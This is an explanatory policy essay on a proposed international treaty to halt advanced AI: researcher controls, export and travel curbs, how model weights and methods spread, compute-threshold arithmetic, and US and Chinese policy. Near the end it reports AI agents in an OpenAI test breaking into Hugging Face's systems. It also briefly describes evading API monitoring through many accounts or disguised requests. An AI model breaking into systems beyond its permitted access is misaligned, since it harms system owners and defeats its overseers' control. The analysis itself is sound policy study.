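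A better bomb design can use less plutonium, but a country still has to produce or obtain some, whereas nobody knows how few chips a better training method might need. Control over plutonium also made up for leaks of nuclear information. Under the MIRI draft, control over chips would itself depend on secrecy, so a leak would do more harm.

Secrecy about AI research would also start late. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier AI, though estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on who is counted. Many of the methods they use are in published papers, so a treaty could at best contain only what companies have kept private and what people discover next.

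Those discoveries might not stay secret for long, even without leaks. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a form of public-key encryption in 1973. The agency kept it secret until 1997, but three researchers at MIT had independently found essentially the same method by 1977. AI laboratories have recently been faster. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its training method private. DeepSeek published R1, along with an account of how it had trained the model, four months later. (OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, so this may not have been an entirely independent discovery.)

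Rediscovery is this quick partly because so many well-funded people are looking for the same things. It would slow down if governments stopped most of the research, which is the aim of Article VIII.

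## What would controls on researchers involve?

To stop a line of research, governments have to know who is able to do it. Article IX of the MIRI draft would have them keep in touch with AI researchers, monitor where some of them work, and punish those who break the rules. It would not restrict where researchers travel. China reportedly already restricts travel by some of its leading AI staff. For 18 days in June 2026, the United States required a licence before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's models.

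### Why know-how travels with people

A paper usually describes a method that worked. It includes little about the attempts that failed, or about how the team noticed that an expensive training run was going wrong and what they changed to rescue it. People who have done this work remember much of what papers leave out, and they take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Researchers' experience is valuable because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which is expensive. An engineer who has seen a dozen promising ideas fail at full scale can save a new employer most of that expense. Few people have this experience. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, guessed that there were fewer than 150 people to whom he would give the computing budget that a frontier model needs.

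Scher points out that algorithmic secrets are also hard to protect because they are often small pieces of knowledge. A company that might notice someone copying hundreds of gigabytes of weights from its servers is unlikely to notice a former employee telling a new colleague which setting to use.

Governments have tried before to control who scientists work for. In the last months of the Second World War, Britain and the United States sent the Alsos Mission to capture German nuclear scientists, partly to keep them away from the Soviet Union. After the war, a secret American programme called Project Overcast hired German rocket engineers.

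### What Article IX asks of governments

Each member state would have an agency to keep in contact with researchers, like the one that dealt with the Canadian optimiser. The state would also have to penalise anyone who did restricted research. Read literally, that includes controlled research, which Article VIII allows under monitoring, so the drafters presumably meant prohibited research. The article requires penalties that fit the violation and are strong enough to deter people, but it doesn't specify them. Scher and colleagues think this may mean severe penalties, and Scher mentions prison. A footnote to the draft suggests that states explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

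Governments would not have to take each other's word that their researchers were complying. The Research Controls division would develop ways to check, and Article IX lists some it could use:

- Interviews: American and Chinese officials would question people who have worked on restricted topics or now work close to them. The researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct.
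- Employment monitoring: officials would keep track of where these people work. They might notice, for example, that six former DeepSeek engineers had all joined a small company that makes farming software.
- Embedded auditors: the United States and China would place staff inside selected organisations, such as former AI companies. If the division selected Mistral, a French AI company, American and Chinese auditors would work in its offices in Paris.

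The first and last of these have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit, and the United States has kept resident inspectors at its nuclear power plants since 1978. But those inspectors are Americans at American plants. A French company would probably find foreign auditors much harder to accept, especially if they came from its competitors' home countries.

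Article IX also has no time limit, so someone who left AI in 2027 to teach school mathematics could still have to attend an interview in 2040.

Scher also considers more intrusive checks, including monitoring software on work computers, secure offices where staff may not bring phones, and lie detectors. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening employees, but suggests that even a weak signal could prompt a closer look.

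Whistleblowers may be more useful than any of these measures, and Scher ranks them first among the ways to find secret projects. If a project has fifty skilled staff, any of them might report it. Article X of the MIRI draft would void any contract that forbids whistleblowers to speak, ban retaliation against them, and have states offer them and their families asylum. Scher would also pay them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects in their cases and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

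### How many people would governments have to watch?

Scher and colleagues give different figures depending on who counts as relevant. The last column of the table assumes that officials interview everyone in a group once a year and that one team can do 200 interviews a year.

| Group | Estimated number | Interview teams needed |
|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust to develop a frontier model | Under 150 | 1 |
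| Technical staff at leading AI companies | About 5,000 | 25 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 350 |
| Employees of major chip and hardware companies | About 1 million | 5,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions, perhaps tens of millions | 50,000 for 10 million people |

The figure of 5,000 is rough. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six models, including GPT-5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. They then allowed for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail to count. Some contributors will have played only a small part, and others will have changed jobs since.

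A list of 5,000 would cover the people best able to run a large training job. Officials could know most of them by name and visit the few companies where most of them work, so the scheme would look like an ordinary inspection regime.

The shorter list would miss many of the people who might invent a better method. The Canadian researchers in the earlier example were academics with eight chips, and many of the innovations that Barnett studied needed no more than that. To include people like them, governments would need something closer to the list of 70,000. Many people on that list would be students or researchers doing exempt work, such as medical imaging. The longer list would also lead to more needless investigations. If interviewers wrongly suspected one innocent person in a hundred, they would open 50 such investigations a year with the shorter list and 700 with the longer one.

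Scher and colleagues suggest watching chip manufacturers rather than the million hardware employees, because a few rogue engineers could not build a chip factory alone. Interviewing ten million programmers every year would require something close to mass surveillance, so governments would have to rely on tips and ordinary criminal law.

A tiered scheme seems the most workable. Officials could interview a few hundred people regularly, check where several thousand work, and otherwise depend on whistleblowers. The scheme would be weakest against a small group trying an entirely different approach to AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a group might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

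### Grants and export licences

The draft's precedent for monitoring employment is the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in 1994. It grew out of an American programme to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Many Soviet weapons scientists had lost their income, and governments feared that they would sell their skills to countries that wanted nuclear weapons. The centre paid them to do civilian research and kept them in contact with scientists abroad.

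A halt on AI development would put many specialists out of work, so Scher and colleagues see payments to them as a useful addition to penalties. But paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million each would cost $5 billion a year, and some now earn far more than $1 million. Payments would also do little to deter someone who wanted to build superintelligence out of conviction.

American export law also controls what people learn. It treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export. A chip company in California may need a licence to show certain designs to an Iranian engineer on its staff, while two American employees can discuss the same designs without one. Article IX would apply to all three, because its coverage depends on what people have worked on, not their nationality.

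In a June 12, 2026 letter to Anthropic, the Commerce Department greatly extended this kind of control by treating API access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as an export, whatever the user's country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this unprecedented. It says the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if the users did not receive the underlying technology or source code.

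Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the order also covered its own foreign staff. Two weeks later the department exempted these employees and those of certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. On June 30 it ended the licence requirement for both models, explicitly including deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for future models. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

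This control restricted use of a model and did little to contain know-how. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who lost access to Mythos 5 on June 12 still knew whatever she had learned while helping to build it.

### China's limits on travel

China has gone further by restricting researchers' movements. Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval to travel abroad, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Officials reportedly choose whom to restrict by their importance to the country as well as by rank or employer. Some AI engineers previously had to report their travel plans but did not always need permission.

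In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now also need approval to travel, even for short trips (published in The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the Chinese ministry Bloomberg contacted did not reply. It is unclear how many people the limits cover.

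The evidence is firmer for a regulation that took effect on September 15, because the government published it. The regulation lets officials stop a citizen from leaving China if the person has broken the rules on exporting or importing technology in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. Officials need not tell the person about the ban if doing so could harm national security or a criminal investigation, according to ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026).

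*841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, points out that the regulation does not require people in general to get approval before leaving. The approvals Bloomberg described therefore seem to have another basis. China's internet regulator said the new rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, and that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear.

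China may soon extend its export rules to more of what AI engineers know. A draft it published in October would control the transfer of models, data and the expertise needed to run or copy them, but would let foreign customers keep using Chinese AI services online, according to CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026). If the government adopts the draft, an engineer who advises a foreign company without permission could break the rules and then face an exit ban.

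### Freedom to leave

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China has not ratified, protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, including their own (Article 12). States may limit this freedom, like the covenant's freedom of speech, when national security requires it.

Article IX does not restrict researchers' movement, but the agreement would give governments a reason to do so. Each member must prevent prohibited research within its jurisdiction, and it loses most of its power over a researcher who moves to a state that has not joined. An exit ban would be an easy solution, and Article IX doesn't forbid one. Scher and colleagues expect nearly every state to join eventually, which would leave researchers few places to continue the work. Until then, governments would be tempted to stop researchers from leaving.

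Exit bans would also weaken the protection for whistleblowers. Article X forbids governments from restricting people's movements in retaliation for a report, and requires them to provide travel documents and safe transit. But a ban imposed before any report is made is not retaliation. An engineer who needs permission for every trip could find it very hard to reach a country that would give her asylum. Negotiators could reduce the problem by requiring members to let researchers travel to other member states.

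### Abuse by governments

A government that tracks researchers to enforce a treaty could use the same records against its critics. A longer list of tracked people would make this easier, and almost any programmer could count as having relevant skills. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, told ETV Bharat that China defines national security so broadly that people could easily face exit bans without even basic procedural protections.

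The rule that lets a researcher's government oversee her interviews would protect her from bullying by foreign officials, but she would probably not reveal a secret state project while her own government was listening. Confidential reporting channels would be safer for her.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could put a handful of people in control of superintelligence. They suggest putting the new powers under multilateral control, defining them narrowly and making their use transparent. They also note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people.

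Their comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Anyone who thinks it is far off will see the treaty's powers as the more immediate threat. The close watch the United States already keeps on its people is also a poor reason to let governments watch them more.

### Researchers from poorer countries

Rules based on nationality can especially harm people from countries without leading AI companies, because these people often have to go abroad to learn. In June 2026, their access to AI models also depended on their employer. A Kenyan engineer at Anthropic could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks if the company gave her access. A Kenyan engineer at a Nairobi hospital had no such exemption and could not use even Fable 5, the public model, until July.

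Article VIII's ban on teaching prohibited research would have unequal effects, even though Article IX does not discriminate by nationality. Experienced researchers in California would keep what they know, while a student in Nairobi could not legally learn it from them. Under the exemption for applied work, she could still study how to build a model that reads X-rays, but she would not gain the general expertise her country might want once the halt ended.

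### If AI systems do the research

Controls on researchers, such as interviews and exit bans, would lose most of their purpose once AI systems can do the research. As Scher notes, a secret project would then no longer need human experts.

Scher replies that governments could monitor the AI systems, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Software could scan what users ask models to do and flag restricted research, or chips could be designed to run only models on an approved list. Users might disguise their requests, though. The closest precedent for an approved list is software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

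An agreement could also try to prevent anyone from building models that can do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, limiting computer code to 5% of a model's training text and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. This would probably make models worse at ordinary programming, one of their main business uses. Testers also cannot yet prove that a model lacks an ability.

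Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. They wrote that more capable models would require more invasive controls on how people use AI, and they wanted governments to stop AI development before that point. These controls would cover only chips that inspectors know about.

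## Could an agreement stop the spread?

An agreement could not recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it could slow the other ways capability spreads, though probably for years rather than permanently. The length of the delay depends mostly on how fast training methods improve, so a limit on release would soon lose much of its value without a limit on research.

### What a treaty could slow

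National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models alone have passed one billion downloads and are the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face. No government could find every copy on private drives. Even a cooperative company could not prove that it had deleted its own copies. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) calls this an unsolved problem, because ordinary training leaves copies of a model on many chips and someone may have taken one before inspectors arrived.

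People still need hardware to run a model they have downloaded, but far less than it took to train it. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run it afterwards. According to the Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, more than thirty laptops due on sale in autumn 2026 can run models of roughly 120 billion parameters. One model of that size is gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI could not have trained under the MIRI draft.

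The very largest open models are harder to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for it, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026). Under the MIRI draft, nobody could keep that many advanced chips outside a monitored data centre. But the draft would let people keep clusters of up to sixteen H100s. Such a cluster has about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the weights of the top open models, which Barnett puts at around one terabyte.

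People can also train those weights further. The MIRI draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training would stop a company from openly building a much stronger model on top of Qwen. But a small group without approval could reach the cap in about ten weeks with sixteen H100s, and inspectors might never notice.

Better methods of distributed training, in which many separate sites train one model together, would weaken the cap. Barnett points out that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing such methods. Governments could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster may have, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. But they could do little about people who get more out of a model without training it at all, by letting it reason for longer. (Very long reasoning takes many chips too, which would help inspectors.)

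Distillation needs little data. When DeepSeek released R1, it also published six smaller models, made by fine-tuning existing open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. A company that wanted as many answers from a rival's API could spread its requests across 1,000 accounts, with only 800 requests from each, which looks like ordinary use.

Identity checks would make distillation harder. In June 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the American government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. A treaty could require similar checks for all the strongest closed models, but it would also have to cover resellers, who buy access and pass it on. If the treaty let companies keep training stronger closed models, distillers would always have a better model to copy. If it halted that training, distillers could catch up with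 the best existing closed model but would struggle to surpass it.

There is no good public data on the theft of model weights. Commey lists theft as one way attackers obtain a model but does not measure it. Copying the weights would be quick, since a terabyte takes a little over two hours on a one-gigabit connection. A company could limit outgoing traffic from its servers to a hundredth of that speed, which would stretch the copying to nine days. However, Barnett cites work by Brown and colleagues on thieves compressing the weights first, which would shorten the transfer.

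Insiders are harder to stop. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. A treaty could set security standards and limit training, which would leave fewer new models to steal. But it might also create new opportunities for theft. The MIRI draft would put American and Chinese inspectors at each other's training sites and let the treaty's technical body ask for copies of partly trained models.

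A limit on releasing weights would not stop laboratories from rediscovering methods on their own. DeepSeek published R1 only four months after OpenAI introduced o1. Only limits on research and training could slow rediscovery, and Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. Barnett also suggests that, until AI systems can do the research, a government would struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

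Finally, a developer in a state that has not joined could ignore the agreement and publish whatever it liked. According to Just Security, Chinese models lead American ones in both monthly and total downloads on Hugging Face, so an agreement without China would leave out the main supplier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

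That second delay is longer because other countries have few chips. Gomes cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. All other countries together have the remaining 10%, and some of them are American allies that would probably join the agreement.

A tenth of the world's chips is still a lot, and chips can be smuggled. By December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months. At the price Scher and colleagues give for H100s, $160 million would buy about 5,000 of them. In a single data centre, that many chips could have passed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in two or three days. Export controls could therefore hold non-parties back for a while, but a treaty would eventually need sanctions or force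 to stop a determined non-party.

### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous model would take ten times as much computation as the treaty allows. On the day governments sign, it needs 10²⁵ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁴. (Nobody knows the real margin, which could be much larger or already gone.) If better methods divide the computation needed by r every year, a margin of M lasts

t = log M / log r years.

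If the compute needed for the dangerous model falls threefold each year, it will be 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two, and will drop below the cap after about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold each year, it will reach the cap in 1.3 years.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Where the rate comes from | A tenfold margin lasts | A hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Illustration of strict research limits | 8.8 years | 17.6 years |
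| 2x | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3x | Scher and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6x | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 60x | High end in Barnett | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The 3x rate comes from a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.83x efficiency gain per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2x to 6x.

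The 6x rate comes from a later paper that Ho co-wrote, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The paper puts many models on a single scale of capability. It then compares Llama models that Meta trained in the same way but at different sizes, to measure how much extra computation raises capability. On average, multiplying the computation by e (about 2.7) raised the score by 0.168. Leading models had been gaining 0.297 a year beyond what their extra computation explained. To get the same gain from computation alone, a developer would have had to multiply it by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

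That estimate is very uncertain because it relies on just three families of models, all from one company. The Llama 2 models alone give 4x a year, the Llama 3.1 models give 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. At 1x, methods aren't improving and the threshold lasts forever, while at 50x, a tenfold margin is gone in seven months. The 3x and 6x rates may also both be too high under a cap, because the cap itself could slow progress.

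A cap on training computation would slow AI progress even without limits on research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about 5x a year. Methods also become 3x as efficient each year, so developers gain the equivalent of 15 times as much computation annually. A cap would leave only the 3x gain from methods. But according to the same report, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the MIRI draft's limit. After about four years of 3x gains, developers could train models as good as those without exceeding the limit.

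The table's 1.3x rate is only an illustration, and nobody has shown that research limits could achieve it. Those limits would have to slow progress to about a quarter of its speed at the 3x rate. A tenfold margin would then last 8.8 years instead of 2.1.

### Why each limit needs the other

Given these numbers, a limit on release can't last by itself. If a company keeps the weights of a 10²⁵ FLOP model private, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, another developer can build an equally capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP about two years later. A release rule based only on FLOP might even allow that developer to publish it.

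Research limits depend just as much on release limits. Suppose an American company trained a closed model with 10²⁶ FLOP before the agreement began. Developers who obeyed the cap would need 4.2 years to match it if algorithmic efficiency improved 3x a year, and 17.6 years if research limits slowed that to 1.3x. If the company published the weights, everyone would have the model that day, so more effective research limits would mean more years of delay lost to a single release. The MIRI draft has no rule on existing closed models, which is a serious flaw because its halt might have to last for decades.

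It would be worse still if the published model could do AI research, because the yearly rate could then start rising again.

### Who is delayed

The threshold arithmetic treats everyone alike, but withholding a model delays some people more than others. Commey models a laboratory that has finished a model useful to both attackers and defenders. It can:

- keep the model behind an API;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later;
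- publish it at once with safeguards;
- publish it at once with almost no restrictions.

Three groups would want a model whose open release an agreement had blocked. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil one or find a foreign substitute. Opportunistic adversaries mostly can't, but many of them would use a free download. Defenders, such as open-source software maintainers, are scattered across many organisations.

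Commey assumes that while the laboratory withholds the model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ. The chance that a group has one by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), and the average wait is 1/λ. In the baseline case, λ is 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance of having a substitute after one year is 61% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders. Publishing the model at the start would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders.

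Withholding a model favours sophisticated adversaries whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. That alone doesn't mean the laboratory should publish it, because a release is irreversible and would give almost the model's full value to opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get one like it.

Commey compares the four policies by assigning values to the harms and benefits. In the baseline case, the best policy is to give selected defenders the model for 1.72 years and then publish it with safeguards. Publishing it immediately with safeguards is a close second, and offering it only through an API is third. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, API-only access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%.

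These percentages are not probabilities, because Commey picked the ranges to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data. With wider ranges, the API won 32.3% of the time, almost as often as publication with safeguards. Several changes to the assumptions can reverse the results:

- Defenders may find substitutes faster than adversaries. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, publishing adds about 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries over a year.
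- The model may be much more useful for attack than for defence.
- Opportunistic misuse may be severe. The API won 2.5% of the cases in the lowest quarter of the misuse range but 38.2% in the highest.
- Defenders may be too slow to use a head start. If they take two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries find a substitute in three months, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time. Making it longer barely helps.

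A treaty would also change the rates themselves. In Commey's model, a group's rate is the sum of the rates for each route, and one of those routes is a foreign open release. One laboratory can't close that route, but a treaty might. In a made-up example, foreign releases account for 0.40 of the adversaries' rate of 0.95 and 0.50 of the defenders' rate of 0.70. Closing that route would lengthen the adversaries' average wait from about one year to 1.8 years, and the defenders' from 1.4 years to five. The treaty would delay adversaries by about nine months and defenders by more than three years, unless it gave defenders another way to get the model.

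In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's security team tried to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the agents, but models behind commercial APIs refused because their safeguards treated the evidence as an attack. The team finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. One incident can't show how often this happens, and it doesn't justify publishing every model. Commey suggests that emergency responders could hold a vetted model privately or get special access from API providers.

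### Would restriction push people out of sight?

Gomes argues that people who lose access to open models won't stop using AI. If governments offer no alternative, he expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign cloud services and providers beyond the reach of Western regulators. Governments would then know less about what people do with AI and might not be any safer.

His evidence doesn't test this directly. The smuggling case shows that people evade controls on valuable chips, but chips differ from weights. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisation had banned. An office ban is much weaker than a law, and many public AI tools are hosted services whose owners can still watch for misuse. The two million models on Hugging Face show how far open models spread when almost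 nobody restricts them.

The American limits of June 2026 look like a better test, although they restricted closed models. Dawn reports growing interest in open models afterwards, especially Chinese ones. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% in January to 33% in June. But the order to Anthropic came on June 12, so it could not have affected most of that period. Closed models had also been getting more expensive, and Zhipu released GLM-5.2 at about the same time as the order. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily.

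A more basic problem with the argument is that someone who runs an open model on her own computer is already unmonitored. If a ban led her to use an API instead, her activity would be easier to monitor, and if she kept her old copy, nothing would change. The argument works better for people who use open models through ordinary cloud companies, because these companies can keep records and foreign ones might not cooperate with investigators.

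Gomes accepts that a restriction would drive fewer people to where governments can't see them if governments also offered subsidised, monitored cloud services, which a treaty could include. People would also have fewer places to move to if China joined, and *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the US and Chinese governments have both signalled plans to rein in open models. Gomes notes that some people would still evade the rules, and they would probably include the criminals whom a treaty against misuse is mainly meant to stop.

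### Could governments enforce a ban?

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answers depend a lot on whether the ban covers publishing, hosting, business use or private use.

A ban on publishing would be the easiest to enforce within member states, because few companies can train a model near the frontier and inspectors would only have to watch for new uploads.

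Governments could also regulate the websites and cloud companies that distribute models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that bad actors would need a platform like Hugging Face to get banned weights, or a company like Amazon to run them, and that both are subject to American law. It compares a ban with gun control and copyright law, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

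Copyright law is a better comparison than gun laws, because police can't seize every copy of a file. It hasn't ended film piracy, but it keeps most businesses from selling pirated films. But Tech Policy Press overstates how much people need the platforms. In 2023 the French company Mistral released a model by posting a torrent link, which let people copy the file from each other's computers. Anyone who downloads a model this way can run it on a suitable laptop without a cloud company. A website that checks uploads against a list of banned files would also miss a slightly retrained copy, because changing any weight changes the file's fingerprint.

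Business use raises harder questions. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat an American company that runs one on its own servers, a model improved by an American startup, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Regulators could write rules for each case, but they would have to decide how much a developer must change a model before it counts as a new one. The ban would also affect many businesses. In a survey of startup founders that the accelerator Y Combinator and its allies cited in July 2026, nearly half of respondents used open-weight models in their products.

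Banning private use would mean searching people's computers, and a treaty probably shouldn't try.

A ban on publishing and hosting would stop most businesses and many casual criminals from getting new models. In Commey's terms, it would reduce opportunistic misuse but do much less about sophisticated adversaries. That reduction would be worthwhile for a treaty against misuse. A treaty against superintelligence has the advantage that turning an illegal copy into something much stronger would still take a lot of chips.

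### What the delay would be for

Supporters can accept that nobody could stop the spread completely and still argue that a delay is worth having. Scher and colleagues argue that even if better defences eventually make critical software safe, attackers may get capable models before that work is finished. On this view, a treaty could give defenders time to finish it.

For cyberattacks, defenders would have to use that time to get fixes onto people's machines, which takes longer than finding flaws. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks and ranks flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who defend critical systems. Commey notes that it had begun receiving reports, but the announcement included no figures on how quickly fixes followed. Commey would tie any head start for defenders to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, because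 reaching a set date doesn't show that anyone has used the time.

Not everyone thinks a delay in cyber capability is worth much. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, but governments would panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. This is plausible, but a ban adopted in a panic would leave the criminals with the models they already had. The essay describes bioterrorism as scarier, though somewhat less so because most bioterrorists are incompetent. A delay in bioterrorism capability would have to last long enough for slower work, such as setting up screening of synthetic DNA orders.

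If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, governments would need the time for safety research and for building a way to enforce a longer halt. Barnett wants them to find existing AI chips, keep chip-making concentrated in a few places, and require new chips to report their location. Location reporting would help only after the new chips had replaced most of the older ones, which could easily take longer than the 2.1 years that a tenfold margin lasts at 3x a year. If research limits stretched that to 8.8 years, governments would have a much better chance of finishing in time. Scher and colleagues think even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but doubt anyone could count on it being enough.

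A delay can also leave governments worse off if they waste it. Chips would keep spreading to more owners and closed laboratories might keep training stronger models, so a later halt would be harder to enforce. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model and progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse, but a state that refuses inspections today can accept them later. This is a reason to limit dangerous releases even before governments agree on inspections. Without inspections, other countries can still see whether a company has published its weights, but not whether it is secretly training a model.

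## Would the United States and China accept limits on open release?

Neither government has agreed to stop its own companies from publishing model weights. The Trump administration has removed one Chinese company's products from its civilian agencies and considered wider action against Chinese models, but it lets American developers publish theirs. The Chinese government promotes open models abroad, though its officials discuss keeping the best ones in China.

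A treaty would require each government to restrict its own developers. Restricting a rival's models is much easier politically but does far less to slow diffusion. If the United States banned Kimi K3.1 Pro, American businesses would lose a cheap model, while criminals who had already downloaded it could keep using it.

### American policy on American models

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open models as a source of innovation and let developers choose between open and closed release. President Trump added some oversight in an executive order on June 2, 2026, after Claude Mythos Preview showed how good AI was becoming at finding software flaws. The order created a voluntary scheme that lets the government test certain models in the 30 days before release.

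On August 4, White House officials told AI companies that the scheme would exempt open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The scheme would cover only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that an exempt model might later face review if its abilities improved sharply.

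Exempting open models is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse, since developers can't withdraw them once they are released. Officials might reply that open models lag closed ones by several months, so the government will already have seen similar abilities, but knowing about those abilities wouldn't stop anyone from releasing a model that has them.

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also argued that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of its adoption. A treaty would take even longer to adopt, although the MIRI draft would give its Director-General emergency powers to deal with this problem.

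Trump's position is unclear. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. That same week, Fox News reported him as saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Perhaps he would accept national rules but not an international regulator. If so, he would reject the MIRI draft's technical body but might agree to rules that the American and Chinese governments each enforced on their own companies.

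### American measures against Chinese models

American officials have been more willing to act against Chinese models. The New York Times reported that the White House preferred banning particular Chinese models to banning all of them, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. By mid-November, the White House had not banned any.

Many of the officials' complaints concern how Chinese companies built their models. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips and of distilling American models. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. None of these complaints would apply to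 a company that bought its chips legally and trained on its own data, even if it published a dangerous model.

The strongest American measure so far is a Department of Homeland Security order against DeepSeek, signed on July 24 and published on October 20. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with other companies' tools built on them. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order doesn't cover national security systems. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

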